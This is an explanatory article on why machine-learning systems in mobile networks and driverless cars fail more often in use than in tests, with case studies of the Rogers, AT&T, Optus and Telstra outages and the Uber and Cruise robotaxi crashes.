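# Why AI failures in telecom networks and self-driving cars are costly, and why tests miss them

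## How AI is used in cars and networks, and why test scores can mislead

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers fit a mathematical model to recorded examples instead of writing a rule for each decision. Driverless taxis depend on such models to recognise other road users and choose a path. Mobile networks use them for narrower tasks, such as predicting when a base station can switch off some of its cells. Before release, developers usually test a model by counting its errors on examples they kept out of training, and models often score very well. The error rate can be several times higher in use. In both industries, an error can injure someone or cut off many people at once.

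Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) applied that idea to 126 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They judged that 72 entries concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. News reports favour severe events, so this ratio is a poor guide to how often failures hurt people. The paper also traces many prediction errors to differences between the environment where a system operates and the one its training data came from.

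### The chain in a driverless car

A driverless car repeats one cycle many times a second. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects and road features in the recordings, prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software picks the car's path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors of the largest driverless system with published details. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog. The system also uses a stored high-definition map.

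In a self-driving car, learned models do most of the processing after the sensors collect data. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a "sensor fusion encoder" combines the camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their properties. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, runs alongside it. Waymo built this model with Google's Gemini to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should turn around. A "world decoder" then takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path.

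Driving systems separate a fast model from a slow one so that the car can react quickly. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. Predicting traffic is hard because, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, a forecast has to capture social conventions as well as the laws of physics.

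Before the car follows a path, a separate onboard layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent but also AI-based, and according to its 2025 account, the world decoder produces signals for the check. Some errors could therefore affect both the path and the check, and neither post reports how often the layer stops bad paths.

When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car sends a question to a person. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistance staff answer specific requests but do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, and the driving software can reject their answers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception from the company's letter to Senator Ed Markey. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a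 lane, though Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance, and all seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts the claim, citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car.

### The chain in a mobile network

A phone connects by radio to a base station. Base stations and their controllers make up the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which identifies subscribers, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic to other networks. Staff and software in an operations centre monitor this equipment, change its settings and deal with faults.

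3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, chose three main uses for learned models in the RAN:

- Energy saving: the network shifts traffic away from lightly used cells and switches them off.
- Load balancing: the network spreads phones across cells according to predicted load.
- Mobility optimisation: a model helps select the cell that will take over a moving phone.

Gao, Centonza and Cao, who lead the 3GPP group responsible, write that these functions need input from neighbouring base stations. Bad data at one station can therefore affect decisions at its neighbours.

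In the core network, learned models are found mainly in the Network Data Analytics Function. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them. According to the paper, the core used to set the parameters of a data session, check whether the customer's application was getting the service it needed, and correct the parameters, sometimes repeating the process several times. In the newer design, a model predicts the starting parameters. Other models forecast surges of signalling traffic or estimate where a phone is, and the positioning model can run on the phone, at the base station or in the core. Xingqin Lin describes another function, for the operations centre, that turns data on network status and service events into analytics reports.

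Standards define what equipment can exchange, but they don't show which features operators have switched on. This makes it harder to identify the learned parts of a network than those of a Waymo car, and a network failure may involve no learned model at all. 3GPP does plan for models that perform poorly after release. Its draft study *TR 28.858* (2024) lists the "handling of underperforming ML trained models in live networks" among its use cases.

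### What a held-out test measures

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image or an hour of load readings, with the right answer y. Developers keep some examples back for a held-out test. Because all the examples usually come from the same source, the test shows how the model performs on new examples of the same kind. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists this in-distribution accuracy separately from robustness to data of a different kind, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

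P_train(x, y) is the probability of each combination of input and answer in the training data, and P_field(x, y) is the same quantity in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_field(x, y)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume the data a system meets in use will have the same distribution as its training data. The literature calls this the closed-world assumption. They classify the ways it can fail by which part of the distribution changes. A change over time in the relation between inputs and answers is usually called concept drift.

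| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y given x) | Developers trained a camera model on daytime images, and the car drives at night | A festival brings a rural cell far more phones than it had in the training data, but a given load still produces the same throughput |
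| Label shift | P(y), how often each answer is right | P(x given y) | A car moves from a suburb to a city centre, where more road users are pedestrians, who look the same as before | A storm raises the share of alarms that come from power loss, and a power-loss alarm looks as it always did |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the right answer for a given input | P(x) | A city lowers the speed limit on streets without signs, so the same image calls for a lower speed | A new unlimited tariff means that the same number of phones at the same hour produces more traffic |

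Covariate shift is harmless if the model gives the right answers for the inputs that become more common, but where training examples were scarce, the model's existing errors show up more often. Concept drift changes the right answers themselves, so even a model that was perfect at release starts making errors. Tests on old recordings cannot reveal these errors, because the recordings contain the old answers.

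Label shift, a change in how common each type of object is, causes errors because a model's predictions depend partly on how common each type was in its training data. Suppose pedestrians are three times as likely as other objects to appear as a certain blurred shape. In a suburb where 10% of objects are pedestrians, Bayes' rule gives a 25% chance that the shape is a pedestrian: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9). Downtown, where 40% of objects are pedestrians, the chance is 67%: 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6). A model that uses the suburban rate will dismiss too many pedestrians downtown, even though pedestrians look the same in both places.

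Hodge and colleagues list mundane causes of failure, such as blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, more fog than the designers allowed for, and a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. They also list sampling bias, since some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record. Small changes in the environment can also cause failure. The National Academies recount a drone race in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

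Developers of driverless cars limit their risk by setting an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition, which comes from the engineering association SAE. An ODD can be very narrow. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which the car moves only within parking areas at up to 30 km/h.

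In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the car drives safely inside its ODD, that the system detects when the ODD's conditions no longer hold, and that the car then reaches a safe state. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with a shared method for validating vehicles, only in June 2026.

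Defining an ODD does not remove distribution shift, because a model can still be weak on inputs inside it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but the detector can also fail on European signs. The training images may include too few examples of a rare sign, or training can fail to capture a sign despite enough images. Out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods that flag inputs unlike the training data, is meant to catch such cases while the detector is in use.

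### A rare case that becomes common

Take a model that is right on 99.5% of ordinary cases and 60% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of the test, the error rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.895%, or about 0.9%.

If rare cases make up 10% of what the model meets in the field, the error rate is

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 40% = 4.45%, or about 4.5%.

Errors are five times as frequent in the field as in the test, although nobody has changed the model and the test contained no mistake. This is the simplest form of covariate shift. Rare cases cause a little under half of the errors in the test but about nine in ten in the field.

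A test score can steer development the wrong way. Using the same numbers, suppose one team removes every error on ordinary cases while another raises accuracy on rare cases from 60% to 80%. The first team's model looks better on the test, with an error rate of 0.4% compared with about 0.7% for the second team's. In the field, however, the first team's model is wrong 4% of the time and the second team's about 2.5%.

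### Four parts of the test-field gap

The test-field gap is the difference between a system's measured performance before deployment and its performance in use. It comes from distribution shift, sampling error, feedback from the system's own actions, and a metric that does not measure harm.

**Sampling error** comes from the finite size of a test. If the true error rate is p and the test has n cases, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the rare cases above, p is 40%. With ten of them in the test, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and in roughly one test in twenty the model would make at most one mistake, so it would appear at least 90% accurate when its true accuracy on these cases is 60%. With a thousand rare cases, the standard error drops to 1.5 points. More data from the same source reduces sampling error but does not correct for distribution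 shift. Demonstrating safety statistically for deaths and severe injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

**Feedback** occurs when a system's output changes its next input. An open-loop test replays fixed recordings, so if the car brakes, the recorded traffic carries on as before. Waymo considers such replay insufficient for this reason and relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the traffic reacts. Small steering errors can also compound, because each one moves the car further from the positions in its training data. Feedback occurs in networks too. When a load-balancing model moves phones from one cell to another, it raises the load in the second cell, and that load is an input to the next decision there. Models controlling two neighbouring cells could each score well on recorded data and still pass the same phones back and forth.

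A closed-loop simulator is only a partial remedy, because it has to predict how other drivers would react. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the automated "Critic" that grades the driving from one foundation model. This presumably saves a lot of work, but a situation that the foundation model represents badly may then be missing from both the simulation and the grading. Waymo says that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replace experience with the software fully in charge. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it has the most such experience, but it is also admitting a limit of its own simulator.

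**The metric** may measure something other than harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the "disengagement" reports that California required from companies testing self-driving cars, which recorded test interventions and mileage. A company can record few disengagements because its software is good or because it chose easy streets. Crash counts can also mislead if they aren't divided by miles driven. In a network, a traffic forecast that is off by 5% on average may be excellent at 3 a.m. but far too low during the evening peak, when an underestimate leaves a needed cell switched off.

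Even when a metric is relevant, the score considered good enough can be too low for safety-critical use. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee on this subject, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while designers of safety-critical systems would like errors of about one in a billion. A system with 97% accuracy has an error rate thirty million times higher than that.

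Field error minus the test score equals the sum of the first three parts: the sampling error, the change due to distribution shift, and the change due to feedback. The metric does not fit into this sum because harm is measured in different units than errors. Converting errors into harm requires knowing how much harm each failure causes.

### From error rates to costs

The simplest estimate is

expected cost = number of decisions × failure rate × cost per failure.

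With 100,000 decisions a day, the model above makes 895 errors at the test's mix of cases and 4,450 at the field's. If every error costs the same, the daily cost rises about fivefold. Errors on rare cases may well cost more, since odd situations on the road are often dangerous. If an ordinary error costs $1 and a rare-case error costs $100, the same shift in mix raises the daily cost almost tenfold, from about $40,500 to about $400,500.

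The formula gives an average, which can hide days when many units fail together. In a common-cause failure, this happens because the units share a cause, such as the same software or the same event. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. If, for illustration, each car had a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of stopping in traffic and needing help, an average of three cars would stop each day. If the stops were independent, twelve or more would occur on the same day only about once in forty years, and the 70 agents would have little to do.

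Now let all the stops share one cause, so that on one day in a thousand the whole fleet stops and on the other 999 days no car does. The average is still three a day. The worst day now has 3,000 stopped cars, a thousand times the average. Intermediate cases are bad as well. For N cars that each fail with probability p, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the daily count is

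N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

With no correlation, the standard deviation here is 1.7 cars. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 9.6, because the fleet contains so many pairs of cars.

The cost per failure also rises on such a day. If each request took an agent five minutes, 70 agents would need more than three and a half hours to answer 3,000 requests, and in the meantime the stopped cars would block buses, ambulances and each other. An average of three stopped cars a day would therefore cost much more in total if all the stops happened on one day than if they happened a few at a time. The simple formula would give the same total for both because it uses a fixed cost per failure.

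Learned models make failures with a shared cause more likely in one respect, because identical copies of a model make the same error on the same input, while human drivers respond differently to the same unfamiliar event. Ordinary software and configuration can link units just as closely. The core of a mobile network does this by design, since millions of phones depend on the same few systems for every call.

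## Network outages at Rogers, AT&amp;T, Optus and Telstra: what a failure costs

Between 2022 and 2026, routine changes to shared network systems caused serious outages at four operators: Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States, and Optus and Telstra in Australia. Investigators blamed configuration errors, a missing software update and poor checks. None of the published causes was a learned model, but the outages are still good evidence of the harm a wrong network-wide action can do, because equipment responds to a command the same way whether a person or a model issued it.

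### Rogers and AT&T: minutes from change to collapse

Rogers' core network failed on 8 July 2022, partway through an upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed traffic into the core, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecom regulator. The filter had limited how many internet routes those routers passed on. Without it, they sent their full routing tables to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power. The core began to fail within two minutes. Rogers carried mobile and fixed-line traffic over the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service. Recovery took about 26 hours.

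Xona Partners found that a limit on incoming routes could have protected the core routers, but Rogers had not set one. Rogers also did not test the change in a laboratory, because an algorithm had rated it as low risk. The upgrade had seven phases, and Rogers rated the first as high risk. By the sixth phase, which included the filter, the algorithm had lowered the rating to low because earlier phases had succeeded. At that rating, the change also did not require extra scrutiny or higher approval.

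The review does not describe this algorithm as a learned model, but it made a mistake similar to that of a model under distribution shift. The earlier phases involved other changes, so their success was little evidence that deleting a filter was safe. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a type of change that fails 45% of the time still succeeds five times in a row about one time in twenty.

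Many Rogers customers could not reach 911, though the published review redacts the share of calls that failed. Rogers promised that afternoon to credit customers for the lost service. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had since addressed the cause.

AT&T's network failed almost as quickly. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that AT&T made a faulty change at 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024 and that the nationwide outage began three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* explains that AT&T had added a misconfigured piece of equipment without proper review. The error triggered an automatic shutdown of all the company's wireless connections,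 according to Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* (2024), so ordinary automation spread one equipment fault nationwide.

The AT&T outage affected 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 calls to 911. Full recovery took at least 12 hours, but AT&T said three-quarters of its mobile customers had network access at around 5 a.m. Central Time, a little over two hours after the outage began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024). If three-quarters of the devices were offline for 2.25 hours and the rest for 12, the average would be about 4.7 hours, so multiplying 125 million devices by 12 hours would greatly overstate the loss.

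The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network that police, fire and ambulance crews use. According to the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, AT&T restored FirstNet first but did not notify FirstNet's customers until three hours after the outage began, nearly an hour after their service had returned. The US Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that the outage put first responders' readiness at significant risk.

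AT&T offered many of the affected customers a $5 credit, according to Cablefax's *AT&T outage*. The FCC criticised the company for failing to test, review and approve the change properly, and referred the case to its Enforcement Bureau, according to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*. In 2024, AT&T agreed to pay a $950,000 penalty over a different 911 outage, in August 2023, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC*.

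### Optus: a smaller outage linked to two deaths

The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 was much smaller, but it had the most serious known consequences. It began shortly after midnight with a firewall upgrade and lasted about 14 hours. RNZ (2025), citing an independent review by Kerry Schott, reported that Optus had given its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Schott counted at least ten mistakes by the two companies.

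Most ordinary service continued during the Optus outage, but about 75% of the more than 600 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed in the affected part of the network, or roughly 450 calls, according to Information Age. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, an earlier government statement, counted over 600 blocked calls and linked the failure to three deaths. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) put the number of deaths at two by the time Schott's review appeared.

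For most of the day, nobody outside Optus's network noticed the outage. Telstra runs the national centre that answers Triple Zero calls. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its systems had worked normally and that it learned of the outage from Optus's televised press conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. A call that fails inside Optus's network never reaches the centre, so the centre has no record of it. Optus told the government about a problem with emergency calls at 2:45 p.m. and said seven minutes later that it had fixed the problem.

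A phone can sometimes "camp on" to another operator's network to make an emergency call when its own is down. Many phones failed to do this during the Optus outage. TelSoc's *News and Events* describes this as a deeper problem that Schott's review found, beyond the errors in the upgrade.

During the Rogers outage, the company's base stations kept transmitting after its core network had failed, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete their calls. This can be worse for someone who needs an ambulance than having no Rogers signal at all, because a phone that loses its own network can try to place an emergency call through another carrier.

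### Telstra: a server that returned to 2006

Telstra's outage on 8 July 2026 began with a clock that was wrong by almost twenty years. At 2:50 a.m., technicians in Melbourne switched a time server back on after replacing its chassis, and its GPS card supplied a date in 2006. GPS numbers its weeks and returns to zero after 1,024 of them, so a receiver without the right update can report a date from an earlier cycle. Network equipment needs the correct date because, for example, the digital certificates that prove a device's identity are valid only between set dates.

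One bad clock should have done little damage. In 2010, Telstra had built a strict hierarchy in which three national reference clocks fed the time servers, and those servers fed the rest of the mobile core. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external investigation that Telstra commissioned, describes how two later changes weakened it:

- In 2020, Telstra let its servers choose among any time sources they could find. A server could now take its time from equipment that had originally got the time from that same server.
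- In October 2025, the Melbourne server kept losing its link to a source in Sydney, so staff connected it to its own GPS card. This gave the server the same rank as the national reference clocks.

When the Melbourne server came back with the wrong date, other servers copied the date from it and then from one another. Soon most of the available sources gave the year as 2006, and the network equipment accepted it. Relying on the majority of clocks protects well only if their errors are independent. If each of three clocks independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million, but it rises to one in a thousand if two of them copy the third.

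Telstra had known about the missing update. The supplier first warned of the problem in November 2020 and sent a reminder in January 2026, according to Country News. Telstra had judged the update unnecessary because it was not using the GPS card as the server's main time source. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that a change in October 2025 made that judgement wrong, but nobody reviewed it because staff had not properly documented the change. Concept drift causes similar failures in learned models, because the conditions they were trained on no longer hold.

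At about 4 a.m., the systems that register phones on the network began to reset. At its peak, the outage affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, Telstra's chief executive said in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*. Engineers isolated the server at 7:11 a.m., and most services worked again by 10:00. Telstra had dealt with the first fault by 4 p.m., but a related fault disrupted some emergency calls until the next morning. The last problems persisted until 11 July.

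Brady told senators that the maintenance team had followed the correct procedures, but Technology Audit Partners judged the procedure itself inadequate. Telstra had put the work in its highest risk category but still approved it locally, and nobody checked afterwards that the server was giving the correct time. Such a check could have exposed the fault more than an hour before customers began to lose service. A test was also missed at Rogers, where a low risk rating had let staff skip it.

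The investigators mainly blamed Telstra for not treating timing as a function that could bring down the whole network. It was unclear who was responsible for timing, and too few engineers understood it. The two engineers who had worked on the change had reached their shift limit and were on mandatory rest by the time its effects became known.

Over the whole outage, 59,321 emergency calls connected and 611 failed, or about 1%. Each failure automatically started a welfare check. According to Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved*, the company passed the caller's details to an emergency service in 23 cases and referred to the police 148 callers who did not respond. Telstra knows of no life-threatening outcome.

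Telstra had more failed emergency calls than Optus, but no known deaths. Welfare checks and working camp-on probably helped, and luck may have too. At the Optus rate of two deaths in about 450 failed calls, we would expect between two and three deaths among Telstra's 611, with about a 7% chance of none. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two deaths.

### What makes a network failure expensive

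**Shared control functions** turn a local error into a national one. The shared function was the core that carried all traffic at Rogers, and the date at Telstra. After its outage, Rogers decided to build a separate core for mobile service so that one failure would not stop both mobile and fixed lines. Xona Partners considers a shared core a common and legitimate design that balances resilience against cost. With separate cores, the operator has to buy and manage more equipment, and the separation helps only if the operator does not make the same faulty change to both.

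**Floods of reconnecting devices** can prolong an outage or start a new one. If a core network could register 10,000 phones a second, 12 million phones would need at least 20 minutes to reconnect, even in perfect order. In practice they all try at once, many attempts time out, and the same phones try again, so the load can keep growing while few get through. At Telstra, the systems still running could not handle both the returning phones and the normal traffic.

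Rogers avoided a surge of reconnecting phones in 2022 by letting them back onto its network gradually, a lesson from its April 2021 outage. On 1 March 2024, a large spike of medical alert devices reconnecting to Telstra's mobile network triggered a disruption at the national emergency call centre, according to the Australian communications regulator (ACMA, 2024). A fleet of stopped driverless cars can overwhelm its remote assistance staff in the same way.

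**Repairs take hours longer when they depend on the failed network.** Rogers engineers reached their equipment through a management network that ran over the same core, so when the core crashed they lost remote access and could not read the error logs. Their phones were also on the Rogers network, so the company had to hand out competitors' SIM cards. It also had to send staff to remote sites. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because it had made several changes that night and engineers first tried to undo the wrong one.

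Rogers had not set its routers to restore their previous settings automatically if an engineer lost access before confirming a change. Xona Partners was unsure whether automatic restoration would have helped.

Outages also disrupt **services that depend on the operator's network**, so a count of subscribers understates the damage. The Rogers outage stopped Interac, Canada's electronic payment service. In Australia, the company that runs much of the interstate rail network, which reaches train drivers through Telstra's 4G service, paused trains during the Telstra outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*. The Nationals Victoria, part of the federal opposition, said the outage had disrupted payment terminals at up to 80,000 businesses. The party was attacking the government at the time, so this number deserves some caution, but Telstra also told the Senate that payment terminals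 had failed.

### Customer-hours and compensation at Telstra

Telstra's outage affected 8.8 million customers, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*. Service began to fail at about 4 a.m., and Telstra had fixed the initial fault by 4 p.m. If every affected customer had been cut off for all 12 hours, the loss would be

8.8 million × 12 hours = 105.6 million customer-hours.

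This figure is too high for the main fault, because the wrong date spread gradually and most services had returned by 10 a.m. A simple alternative is to assume that the number of people without service rose steadily from zero to 8.8 million and then fell steadily back to zero. This gives 52.8 million customer-hours, half the first figure, regardless of when the peak occurred. The true figure could be lower still, since many people lost only some of their calls.

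By 17 July, Telstra had paid about A$100,000 to 8,000 customers, an average of A$12.50 each. Across everyone affected, this comes to

A$100,000 / 8.8 million = about 1.1 cents per customer,

or about 0.2 cents per lost customer-hour on the lower estimate. Paying A$12.50 to all 8.8 million people would have cost A$110 million. Telstra was still assessing claims, so its final bill will be higher than the July figure, but customers have to apply, and few people will file a claim over a morning without mobile data.

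The compensation reflected very little of the harm. If losing service for an hour cost the average customer just one Australian dollar, the total loss was about A$53 million, more than 500 times what Telstra had paid. That sum leaves out the harm to passengers on stopped trains, sales that shops lost when customers could not pay, police time spent on welfare checks, and the fear of someone whose emergency call failed. It also excludes the faults that continued after 4 p.m. Telstra told senators that it could not count the medical alarms and personal safety devices affected, because its systems register them as ordinary data connections.

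Telstra's board cut Brady's pay by A$607,000, according to The Nightly. That is about six times what customers had received by mid-July. The company moved its mobile timing to newer servers and added tests and alarms. Telstra (2026) told investors that acting on the investigators' findings should not affect its guidance for the 2027 financial year. According to the same notice, ACMA has opened an investigation, which could lead to a penalty.

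An operator that looked only at these direct costs would spend too little on prevention. The failed server was worth about A$30,000. But even if only one maintenance job in 100,000 ended in an outage like this one, the expected loss would be 528 customer-hours per job, which would easily justify the few minutes it takes to check a date.

### Whether AI has caused a public outage

An AI agent with permission to change a core network would work with the same shared functions, often faster than a person. Operators report that automation reduces incidents, and Rogers responded to its outage by automating more of its change process and replacing the risk algorithm. Automation can apply a check every time, but it can also repeat a wrong judgement at every site before anyone notices.

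Having a person watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong would not be enough. At Rogers, that person would have had about two minutes before losing the remote access needed to undo the change. Protection has to come before the command runs, through laboratory tests and limits on what the equipment will accept. Slower failures leave more time to respond. At Telstra, over an hour passed between the wrong date and the first widespread effects, long enough for an automatic check to catch the error.

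None of these four outages has a learned model among its published causes, but that does not settle whether one has ever caused a public outage. Outage reports could easily miss a model's role because investigators usually name the change that broke the network, such as a deleted filter, and do not always establish what proposed or approved it. If a learned model picks a bad setting, the result is a configuration error, the same kind of error a careless engineer could make. The Rogers algorithm became known because the reviewers asked why nobody had tested the change, and many technical passages are still blacked out in the public version of their review.

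Smaller failures are even harder to trace. If an energy-saving model in the radio access network mispredicts demand, nearby customers get slow data or dropped calls for an hour. They can't tell this from ordinary congestion, and a regulator is unlikely to open an inquiry. Evidence of such errors therefore has to come mainly from operators' measurements and from researchers who can compare a model's forecasts with what the network later recorded.

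## Two investigated robotaxi crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Self-driving cars store their sensor data and how the software interpreted it, so investigators can reconstruct a crash in far more detail than a dropped call. Two crashes have unusually full public records. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Each car had detected the woman seconds before hitting her, and investigators found no sign of a faulty sensor in either car.

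### Tempe: an object that kept changing its label

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system and was testing it at night on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman walked a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first labelled such an object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of that label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

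| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
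| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software discarded the record of her sideways movement each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle following the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that to work.

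The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even the correct label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure both.

After the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second before it could brake. Uber had programmed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software could recheck the hazard or the driver could take over, but the driver got no warning that it had begun. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an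 alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The failed predictions mattered more than the pause. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. If it had started braking then, within those limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash. If it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle, it would have stopped several metres short of her, even under the old limits.

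Volvo's emergency braking might also have saved her. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed considerably. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

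**Supervision failed separately from the software.** The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, including from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the pedestrian throughout the 5.6 seconds after the software detected her, and could probably have avoided hitting her. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

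The board also blamed Uber's management. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars in autumn 2017, a few months before the crash. It seldom checked its video recordings of drivers, yet it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in under a year. The driver in the crash had already completed the route 73 times with the software in control. Watching a system that nearly always works makes people inattentive, an effect called automation complacency, and Uber had done little to counter it. The other contributing causes the board found were Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

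### San Francisco: a frontal impact taken for a side impact

After California suspended Cruise's permit, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with a state regulator. Many technical passages in Exponent's report are unreadable in the public version, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. However, the report's timings come from recorded data, and several of its findings are unfavourable to Cruise.

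On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Cruise's software had labelled her correctly and was tracking both her and the Nissan. Their predicted paths suggested they might collide, but the software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

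The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before impact. The Cruise car would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her, but it started half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It estimated that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that the car would then have needed at least 1.1 seconds to stop. Even a driver who responded in two seconds would have needed at least 3.1 seconds in total, slightly more than the time available after the Nissan hit her. But a cautious driver might have slowed earlier, after seeing someone standing in the next lane.

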